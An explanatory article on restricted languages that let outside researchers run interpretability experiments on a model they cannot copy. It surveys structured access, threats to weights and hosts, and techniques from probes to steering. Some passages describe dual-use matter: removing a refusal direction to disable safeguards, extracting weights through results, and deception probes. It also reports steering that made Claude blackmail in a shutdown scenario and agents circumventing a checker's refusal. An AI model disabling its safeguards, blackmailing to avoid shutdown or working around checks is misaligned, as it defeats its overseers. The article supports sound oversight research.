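# Restricted languages for studying an AI model's internals without access to its weights

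## The problem: studying a model's internals while its weights stay secret

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computation inside it. Researchers record the numbers a model produces on the way to an answer, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer. To do this freely, they need the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it. Companies with highly capable models often keep the weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model at will, train away its safeguards and pass it on.

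A restricted language is one proposed way around the conflict. The researcher writes an experiment as a small program in a language that allows only certain operations. The developer's software checks the program, runs it alongside the model on the developer's own machines, and sends back the result. The file of weights never leaves those machines, but the results could still reveal the weights, depending on what the program can do and what the software sends back.

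### Weights and activations

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). For each token, the model looks up a stored list of numbers. This list, or vector, is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it.

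A typical layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one, so the vector at "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

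Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of two numbers, one layer, no attention, and only two possible next words, "sat" and "ran". Its stored list for "cat" is (1, 2) and for "dog" is (2, 1). The layer multiplies a vector (a, b) by the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), which gives (a, b − a). The output weights are (1, 1) for "sat" and (2, 0) for "ran", so the score for "sat" is the sum of the two numbers in the stream and the score for "ran" is twice the first number.

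| | Input "cat" | Input "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Stream at the start | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| What the layer adds | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| Stream after the layer | (2, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Score for "sat" | 5 | 4 |
| Score for "ran" | 4 | 8 |
| Probability of "ran" | 0.27 | 0.98 |

This model has twelve weights: four in the two stored lists, four in the layer's matrix and four in the output. They are the same for both inputs. The numbers in the table are activations, the values a model computes as it turns an input into an output, and they change with every prompt. If a researcher overwrites (2, 3) with (4, 0) while the model is processing "cat", the probability of "ran" rises to 0.98. Changing an activation during a run to see the effect is called an intervention. The researcher needs access to the stream while the model runs, but not a copy of the weights.

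### What black-box testing misses

Black-box access lets an outsider only choose a model's inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them observe or change its internal computation, though definitions differ. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" only for full access, including the weights. It introduces "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which outsiders can run arbitrary processes on a model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies a limited view of the activations as "grey-box". A restricted language is meant to provide de facto white-box access.

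An auditor with only black-box access can find faults in a model but can't prove that there are none, because the auditor can try only finitely many prompts. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. A black-box tester who suspects political pandering can only collect suspicious replies, but a tester who can read the model's activations can train a classifier on them to distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably holds no record of the difference to pander to, though the classifier may just be weak. Success shows little about pandering, because a model may well register a user's politics without flattering them.

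Their other arguments are about finding faults. Gradients measure how a small change in one number would shift the output, so a tester who has them can move towards a failure step by step. Many black-box attacks estimate the same gradients slowly, from thousands of queries. Attackers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box work on open models, then transferred them. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, so an auditor who cannot retrain the model may miss abilities that a thief would soon find. A developer that knows the black-box tests can also patch the answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

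Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, argued that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check on an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated, but they grant that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that methods for reading internal representations are imperfect. Bucknall and Trager, who reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers, found that sampling from a model was enough for many evaluations of the time. Their interviewees agreed that mature interpretability methods would be especially valuable for evaluation but disagreed about how attainable they are. The case for white-box access needs only a fairly modest claim, that some tests are impossible without it and that nobody can find out how good those tests are on the most capable models until somebody is allowed to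 run them.

### The idea of structured access

The proposal to let outsiders work on a model they cannot copy goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). Shevlane pointed out that a trained model is both a file that people can inspect or copy and a tool that performs tasks. A developer can let outsiders use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

The alternative is to publish some of the information and hold back the rest, which Shevlane thought a poor way to control a technology. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and had full use of it. Released information also cannot be recalled and is easy to pass on. In 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights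 turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this case under accidental exposure.

Structured access therefore combines use controls, which set who may do what with the model, with controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web interface and an application programming interface (API). He also suggested that academics might remotely run interpretability tests on an otherwise private model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), similarly suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial customers have.

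Bucknall and Trager sorted access to a model into five groups: sampling from it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and getting background information such as training data. Under both inspecting and modifying, they listed "custom function insertion", which means running a researcher's own computation on the internal values or in place within the model. This is close to letting researchers submit a program. They also found that interpretability is among the kinds of research that need the most access, often to both read and change internals. Yet they left reading and changing activations out of the core features they recommended for a "research API", which were output scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and better documentation.

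Casper and colleagues describe a proposal that comes closer. Auditors would get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop their evaluation on those, and then submit it to run on the real model and data. They consider how to design an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure an open research problem.

### What outside evaluators get

Practice lags far behind these proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as the public. A few had early access or extra privileges, and some government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents. Access to activations or weights remained very rare. Time was also short. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation,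 and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest requires black-box access plus output scores and the model's written reasoning, and takes a few weeks to a few months. White-box access, with what they call comprehensive interpretability research, appears only at the third level. They guessed that this level might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. In one of the few trials they report of technology that protects both sides, Anthropic and the UK institute ran evaluations using PySyft, a framework from the organisation OpenMined. The evaluations ran in secure enclaves, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, and covered only small systems that were not in production.

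More outsiders will soon ask to see inside AI companies' models, but official rules have so far left the depth of access open. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't define the term. In the United States, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month to monitor model safety, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists covers what an auditor may look at.

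### What needs protecting, and from whom

A developer who runs other people's programs alongside a model puts five things at risk: the weights, the architecture (the model's layout, such as its number of layers and the width of its residual stream), other users' data, the host machine, and the model's behaviour for everyone else. Any one of these can be compromised while the other four stay safe, and a safeguard that protects one can be useless for another.

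| What needs protection | How a program could harm it | A safeguard that would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Returns enough numbers to reconstruct them | Cutting the program off from files and the network |
| Architecture | Returns values that give away sizes or layer counts | Keeping every weight on the server |
| Other users' data | Reads activations from someone else's prompt | A rule that results may contain no weights |
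| Host machine | Fills the memory, or breaks out into the operating system | A cap on the size of results |
| Behaviour for other users | Leaves an intervention switched on after its own run | A ban on sending anything out |

The risk in the architecture row is real. Charnock and colleagues point out that the token probabilities some APIs return can be enough to work out a model's hidden dimensions, even without access to activations. The risk in the last row is easy to overlook because nothing is stolen. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, distinguish a jailbreak, where a user tricks a model and the effect ends with the session, from manipulation of the model itself, which persists and affects all subsequent users. A program with permission to write activations falls between the two. Its changes should disappear when the run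 ends, but the developer's software has to ensure that they do.

The person who submits the program may be honest, careless or hostile. An honest researcher stays within the rules. A careless one writes a loop that never ends, or asks for every activation in every layer because that is easier than choosing. A hostile one may work for a competitor or a state. The developer often cannot tell them apart, and vetting offers only limited protection because someone else can get control of a vetted account. Hurel and colleagues recount another case, in which the makers of a trusted chatbot application had passed whatever vetting there was. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to the application and used them to take large amounts of Salesforce customers' data.

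The submitter may also be an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks by itself. Hurel and colleagues name model misbehaviour as a separate source of risk, but concentrate on human attackers and human error. An agent can submit thousands of variants of a program in the time a person needs for one, so it is likely to hit a gap in the checks that a person would probably never find. Agents also weaken the legal safeguards that Casper and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, such as confidentiality clauses and liability for breaches. These can deter the person who signed the contract, but that person may never have read the program. Even without malice, an agent may do damage by trying to get around the checker's refusal so that it can finish its task. The companies that promised to hire auditors also promised controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways",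 in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

These are reasons to judge each program by what the most malicious submitter could do with it, rather than by who wrote it.

### Three questions for any design

A program uses processor time and memory, and a badly confined one can crash the host machine or take control of it. Before running a program, the developer needs some assurance that it will stop and that it will stay within the memory set aside for it.

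A program that does no harm to the machine it runs on can still open a file it shouldn't, contact an outside server, or read the activations from someone else's conversation that the same hardware is processing. Permissions therefore have to cover places inside the model as well as files and network connections.

Controlling how a program uses the machine and what it may read does not stop its results from revealing weights. In the toy model, a program could read the residual stream before the layer has added anything, once for "cat" and once for "dog", and return what it finds. It would finish almost at once and read only an activation that the developer has allowed it to read. But its output would be the stored lists, (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are four of the model's twelve weights. In many real transformers, the stream also starts as a row of the table of stored lists, so a patient researcher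 could copy the whole table one token at a time. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to stop someone from reconstructing a model. A developer could probably publish a small subset of the weights at little risk, whereas the products of weights and the activations that feed into them may be enough to recover the parameters.

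## The operations interpretability research needs

Most interpretability experiments combine a few operations: reading an activation, replacing it with one from another run, removing it, adding something to it, and measuring how sensitive the output is to it. Each operation happens at a hook point, a named place in the model's computation where a submitted program may read or write. Some techniques also need the model's weights or a second model trained on its activations, and these are the hardest to offer to outsiders.

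In the formulas below, h is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and m is whatever the researcher measures at the output, usually the score of one word minus the score of another.

### Reading an activation

The commonest use of a recorded activation is a linear probe. This is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results:

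score = w · h + b

The coefficients w and the constant b are part of the probe, not the model. To find them, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records h for each one, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard probe averages its score over every token, so one harmful sentence in a long document hardly changes the result. Their probes instead take the maximum, either over single tokens or over weighted averages of ten-token windows. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the model already computes the activations they read. Sending the 8% of prompts the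 probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered the error rate further, though the error bars are wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work, but they do little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

The share of deceptive records a probe catches depends heavily on its alarm threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed records of Gemini agents at work through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations at layer 27. Its probe for falsification scored a falsified record higher than an honest one about 98% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The method is an easy substitute for white-box access because it doesn't require Gemini's internals. However, it can only find signs of deception that another model detects from the text,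 so it would miss anything Gemini computed but didn't write down.

Small models aren't always good substitutes for large ones either. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes on Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on 1.5-billion-parameter models, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason. The team also looked for multiple directions, or lists of coefficients, that work as probes. After finding one, they removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. They found 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones. A researcher has to reuse the same activations many times to do this, so a single score from each run would not be enough.

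### Copying an activation from one run into another

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from the source run into the base run:

h(base) ← h(source), effect = m(patched run) − m(base run)

Overwriting (2, 3) with (4, 0) in the toy model was a patch of this kind. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For each of 1,000 factual statements, they added noise to the subject's vectors, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the layer-15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points,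 compared with 1.6 for attention.

A patch changes everything computed after it, so it can't show which route the information took. Path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives. When the toy model reads "cat", its score for "ran" minus its score for "sat", called m, is −1. Replacing the starting stream with the one for "dog" raises m to 4. If the layer still receives the original stream and only the direct route to the output changes, m rises by 2. If only the layer's input changes, m rises by 3, so the layer carries three fifths of the effect.

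*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used path patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers. To repeat this, a program needs hook points at the output of each head and the input of each later component, and must hold activations from two runs at once. It can return as little as one number for each path tested.

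### Removing a component's contribution

Ablation removes a component's output a and checks what breaks. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation: a ← 0
- Mean ablation: a ← the average of a over many inputs
- Resample ablation: a ← the value of a on another input, chosen at random

The measured effect depends on the value that replaces the layer's output. The toy model gives "ran" a probability of 0.98 after "dog". Replacing the layer's output with zero lowers this to 0.73. Using the layer's average over "cat" and "dog" lowers it only to 0.92, and using its output for "cat" gives 0.73 again. Zero can be a value the component never produces, so some of the drop may occur because later layers receive unusual input. Averages and resampled values are more natural, but the program has to run other prompts first to get them.

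Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to check their 26 heads. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model kept 87% of its usual preference for the right name. But when they removed the heads that most directly produced the name, the preference fell by only about 5%, because backup heads took over. An ablation that changes little is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

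Ablation can also target a single direction in the residual stream. If r is a vector of length one, the operation is

h ← h − (r · h) r

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one direction at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The formula for removing the direction is arithmetic that doesn't harm the host machine, but it disables a safeguard during the run.

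Studying individual neurons requires finer hook points. A neuron is one number in the wide middle stage of a feed-forward network, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated settings: prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so such experiments need to write to many places in one run.

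### Adding a vector

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers may take v from a probe or from the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, got theirs from edited text. They had trained one model to turn activations into descriptions and another to turn descriptions back into activations. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit details to mouse details, converted both descriptions back into activations, and took the difference, Δ. They then rescaled it to suit the size of the stream:

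h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The bars mean the length of a vector. The paper applied the steering only at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but it worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd. The paper gives as possible reasons that the plan matters most at another layer or is spread over several tokens.

Researchers also use steering to distinguish features that look the same when they only read a model's internals. Features are directions that an auxiliary model has identified as corresponding to recognisable patterns. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two that were active when Claude answered that grass is green, and both seemed to be about green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was for the codes that web pages use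 for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green. An auditor with read-only access could easily have picked the wrong feature as the one behind the answer about grass.

In the same work, researchers tested several features related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a scenario where an AI assistant about to be shut down has a chance to blackmail someone. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail, but the others had no effect. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated as an influential case. In that work, Anthropic also used steering, in this case to suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test and see whether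 it would then behave worse.

### Taking gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every place tested. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search and picked out 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small for one arithmetic task. Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ (h(source) − h(base)) · ∂m/∂h

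The last term is the gradient of m, with one entry for each number in h. Software can compute the gradients for every hook point in one backward pass, which goes through the model from output to input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored all the connections with only two forward passes and one backward pass, and recovered known circuits better than the slower search did.

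In the toy model, the gradient of m with respect to the starting stream is (3, −2), and the streams for "dog" and "cat" differ by (1, −1). The dot product is 5, which matches the change that patching produced. The estimate is exact only because the toy model is linear. In a real transformer, an attention head may put nearly all its weight on one token, so that a full patch has a large effect even though a tiny change has none. Researchers therefore tend to use gradients to shortlist places, then patch them.

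Gradients also require more work from the developer. Text-generation software discards most activations as soon as the next layer has used them, but the backward pass that computes gradients needs those activations. Running it takes more memory than serving ordinary users does, and often different software.

### Running a chosen vector through part of the model

The logit lens computes word scores before the last layer, by applying the final normalisation and the output matrix U to the stream at a middle layer:

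scores = U · norm(h)

The toy model has no normalisation. After "dog", its lens gives "ran" a probability of 0.73 before the layer adds anything and 0.98 at the end, so the starting vector already makes the right word the most likely one, and the layer raises its probability further.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used the lens on models that they had trained to keep secrets. One hinted at a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. Another knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller model, acting as auditor, received the top words from the lens and had to guess the secret. The lens consistently improved its guesses, as did a method based on sparse autoencoders, described below. Neither worked as well as prefilling, a black-box method in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply ("My secret is:")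 and lets the model continue. This suggests that internal access does not always give better results, though the models were small and the secrets simple.

Newer lenses need gradients as well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may not have written. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how each number in one vector changes with each number in another. The method averages these tables over many token positions to get one fixed matrix for each layer. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) improved the method by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each, and learning which to discard, but the result is still one matrix per layer. If the stream is 10,000 numbers wide, each matrix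 has 100 million entries and takes up 200 megabytes (MB) at two bytes per entry. Building a matrix takes a great many backward passes, but after that a program only needs to multiply h by the matrix and apply the output layer.

*The logit lens zoo*, by the pseudonymous mischief (2026), is a long guide to the many methods of this kind. To support a lens, a restricted language must let the user run part of the model on a vector and get back the few highest-scoring words. The developer can provide this without revealing the unembedding matrix U, but a user who can choose any vector and see every score can work out U's entries.

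### Training a second model on the activations

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features that are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. It computes

f = ReLU(E h + c), ĥ = D f + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E and D are learned matrices, c and d are learned constants, f lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of f at zero, so a combination of a few features, out of many thousands, approximates each activation. A researcher then works out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it most. Cywiński and colleagues ranked features by multiplying each one's average activity on the prompt by log(1/p), where p is how often the feature is active in general, which lowers the rank of features that are almost always active.

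A single activation of width 10,000, at two bytes per number, takes up 20 kilobytes (KB). Training a probe might reasonably use a million of them, or 20 gigabytes (GB). Training a sparse autoencoder often takes 500 million or more, or at least 10 terabytes (TB). A connection carrying one gigabit per second could move 10 TB in about 22 hours. Egress, meaning data leaving the machines that hold the weights, is a more serious problem than bandwidth because nobody can check that many activations by eye.

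Trained probes and autoencoders are much smaller than the data used to train them. A linear probe of the same width takes up 20 KB, a millionth of the 20 GB. A sparse autoencoder with 100,000 features has about two billion numbers and takes up 4 GB. If training happens alongside the model, only the trained probe or autoencoder needs to be exported. Raw data can sometimes be reduced too. A probe that averages its scores over a prompt gives the same answer if the program averages the activations first, so the program can export one vector per prompt instead of one per token. This doesn't work for probes that take the maximum score, which Kramár and colleagues found better on long texts.

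A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from that network's input, instead of rebuilding its own input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* because circuits are hard to trace through feed-forward networks, where a single interpretable feature usually involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Training a transcoder requires matching inputs and outputs from the network, which is twice as many activations as a sparse autoencoder needs.

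The tools that translate activations into text go furthest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call theirs natural language autoencoders. One part, the verbalizer, is a language model that receives h in place of a token and writes a description, z. The other, the reconstructor, reads z and produces an estimate of h. Training reduces

the average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

and the verbalizer earns a higher reward when its description allows a better reconstruction. Both parts start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer it has to reproduce. After a warm-up on text summaries they captured about 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and after full training 60–80%.

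These descriptions helped in a real audit of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the answers had not. But the descriptions also contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions, and the team treats a claim as more likely to be true when it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

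An outside researcher could run such a tool through a simple interface that takes a prompt and returns descriptions. But building one by this method starts from copies of the model, so the developer would have to train and host the tool, or run the researcher's training program on the copies.

### Attention patterns and decisions during generation

For each token, an attention head computes how much to take from every earlier token. These proportions form its attention pattern:

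A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Q and K hold the vectors that the head computes for each position, and d is the length of each vector. Wang and colleagues used these patterns to work out what attention heads did, for example that some of them attended to the name they would then produce. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one head's pattern has a million entries and takes up 2 MB, so a model with 80 layers of 64 heads would produce about 10 GB. Fast attention software also never writes out the full pattern, so a developer would have to run a slower version to let anyone read it.

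Many experiments depend on what the model has just written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered only at the line break, so the program has to find it. One of the simpler probes that Kramár and colleagues tested keeps a running average, in which each token's value is half the new score plus half the previous value, and then takes the highest value reached. The program has to carry that average from one token to the next. A researcher may also want to start steering or stop the run when a score passes a threshold. These experiments need conditions, stored values and some form of repetition. The repetition can be bounded, since a developer can cap the number of tokens in advance.

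### Analyses that use the weights

A researcher can answer some questions about what an attention head would do on any input by reading the weights, without running the model. If W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce a head's query and key vectors, the product W_Qᵀ W_K determines which tokens the head attends to. The product of its output and value matrices, W_O W_V, determines what it copies from them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) combined these products with the model's embedding and unembedding matrices to get tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. The tables showed that ten of the twelve heads in a one-layer model mostly copied tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 5 GB. A program could compute a table on the machine that holds the model and return only a summary, such as a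 score for how much the head copies, but it would need permission to read the weights.

Anthropic's attribution graphs look similar but can manage with less. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's feed-forward networks with transcoders and held the attention patterns fixed, so that they could calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones on a given prompt. They also defined virtual weights, which describe a connection between two features on any prompt. For the direct route through the residual stream, this is

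virtual weight = (vector that feature 1 writes) · (vector that feature 2 reads)

Both vectors come from the transcoder, which researchers train on activations. Anyone who has the transcoder can therefore compute these connections without the model's weights, although tracing routes through attention heads requires those weights too. A good transcoder imitates the model's feed-forward networks, so a developer may not want to share it either.

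Virtual weights are useful, but they have not replaced interventions. The May *Circuits Updates* used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where suppressing only one feature in each group would change the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. It scored 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and its strongest connections to later features, weighted by how often the features are active together. The test was small and preliminary, and even the better score is far from good enough to make the steering experiment unnecessary.

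Parameter decomposition works on the weights throughout. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a model's full list of weights θ into parts that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

One method splits a model's weights into parts that are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. It has been shown to work on toy models. Adding the parts together gives back the model's weights, so a developer could run the method for a researcher but could not safely return all the parts.

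### What each technique needs

The sizes in this table assume a residual stream of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each.

| Technique | Operations | Hook points | Data returned | Can it run beside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Read, multiply, add | Residual stream, often one layer | One score per prompt; 20 GB if a million activations leave for training | Yes, including training |
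| Activation and path patching | Read from one run, write in another | Residual stream; inputs and outputs of components | One number per place tested | Yes |
| Ablation | Overwrite, or subtract a direction | Heads, neurons, residual stream | Change in output | Yes |
| Steering | Add a vector | Residual stream | Generated text | Yes |
| Attribution patching | Read from two runs, take gradients | Any | One number per place tested | Yes, with a backward pass |
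| Logit lens | Apply the output layer to a vector | Residual stream | A few words per token | Yes |
| Jacobian lens | Average gradients, then as for the logit lens | Residual stream, several layers | A few words per token; 200 MB per layer for the matrix | Yes, with many backward passes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read, train a second model | Usually residual stream | Active features; 4 GB for the trained model; 10 TB for raw data | Yes, with a lot of computing time |
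| Attribution graph | Read, train transcoders, take gradients | Feed-forward inputs and outputs, attention patterns | A graph for each prompt | Yes, with a lot of computing time |
| Activation-to-text tool | Read, train copies of the model | Residual stream, one layer | Text | Yes, if the developer hosts the copies |
| Query-key and output-value analysis | Multiply weight matrices | None; reads weights | A summary, or 5 GB per head | Yes, with permission to read weights |
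| Parameter decomposition | Split the weights and test the parts | Weights and activations | Parts of the weights | Yes, but the full result is the model |

Nearly all interpretability techniques can run alongside the model. They differ more in how much of the model the program must access and in whether a small output is enough for the researcher.

### Whether the residual stream is enough

Some researchers think that recording the residual stream and adding vectors to it, even at a single layer, would be enough for a large majority of interpretability work on the most capable models. If they are right, a developer could offer these two operations at one kind of hook point and leave out nearly everything else.

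These two operations cover much of what interpretability research needs. A program that can read h and add to it can also patch it, by adding h(source) − h(base), or remove a direction, by adding −(r · h) r. Probes, steering and the data for most sparse autoencoders need only these operations. Shone and Dunlap say that most current tools are built on learned features, directions in the residual stream, or separate models that describe activations in words, and that few are built on neurons. That fits the claim fairly well, except that the learned features include those of transcoders.

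Access to a single layer looks too restrictive. The Jacobian lens uses a different matrix at each layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected their choice of layer when their steering failed half the time. Most probes do use one layer, but researchers have to try several to find out which. Access to the residual stream before and after the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer would help much more, because subtracting the value before a part from the value after it gives that part's output. It still wouldn't give the attention patterns or show which neurons produced an output.

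Interest in neurons is also growing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Much of the field had turned to learned features because researchers believed otherwise. If Tigges, Kowal and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap are right, an interface designed around the methods common in 2025 would leave out a promising line of work.

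On the other hand, the largest teams have been moving towards research that needs less access. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to break models down into components and explain how they interact. It now puts more effort into monitoring models and investigating bad behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

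Monitoring mostly involves reading activations from the residual stream with a probe, a lens or a verbalizer, which returns a score or some text. Investigations also use steering, which adds a vector to the activations, to check whether what the tool found affected the model's behavior. Judging by these priorities, current safety research uses reading and adding most, and a developer who offered both at every layer would support most of the daily work.

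Investigations often go further than that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, searches of the training data and steering to confirm what their descriptions suggested. The best reading tools are also built using gradients, very large sets of activations or copies of the model. An outsider limited to the residual stream could use a lens or a verbalizer that the developer had built, but would have few ways to find out whether the tool was missing something.

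## How an experiment is written as a program

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) describe a short intervention on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in layer 16 to 10. The model then inverts the meaning of its answer, producing "lie" rather than "truth". A researcher can write this experiment as a hook, a configuration or a graph, with the same effect on the model. But before the experiment runs, the developer can learn far more about what it will do from some of these forms than from others.

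### Three ways to write one intervention

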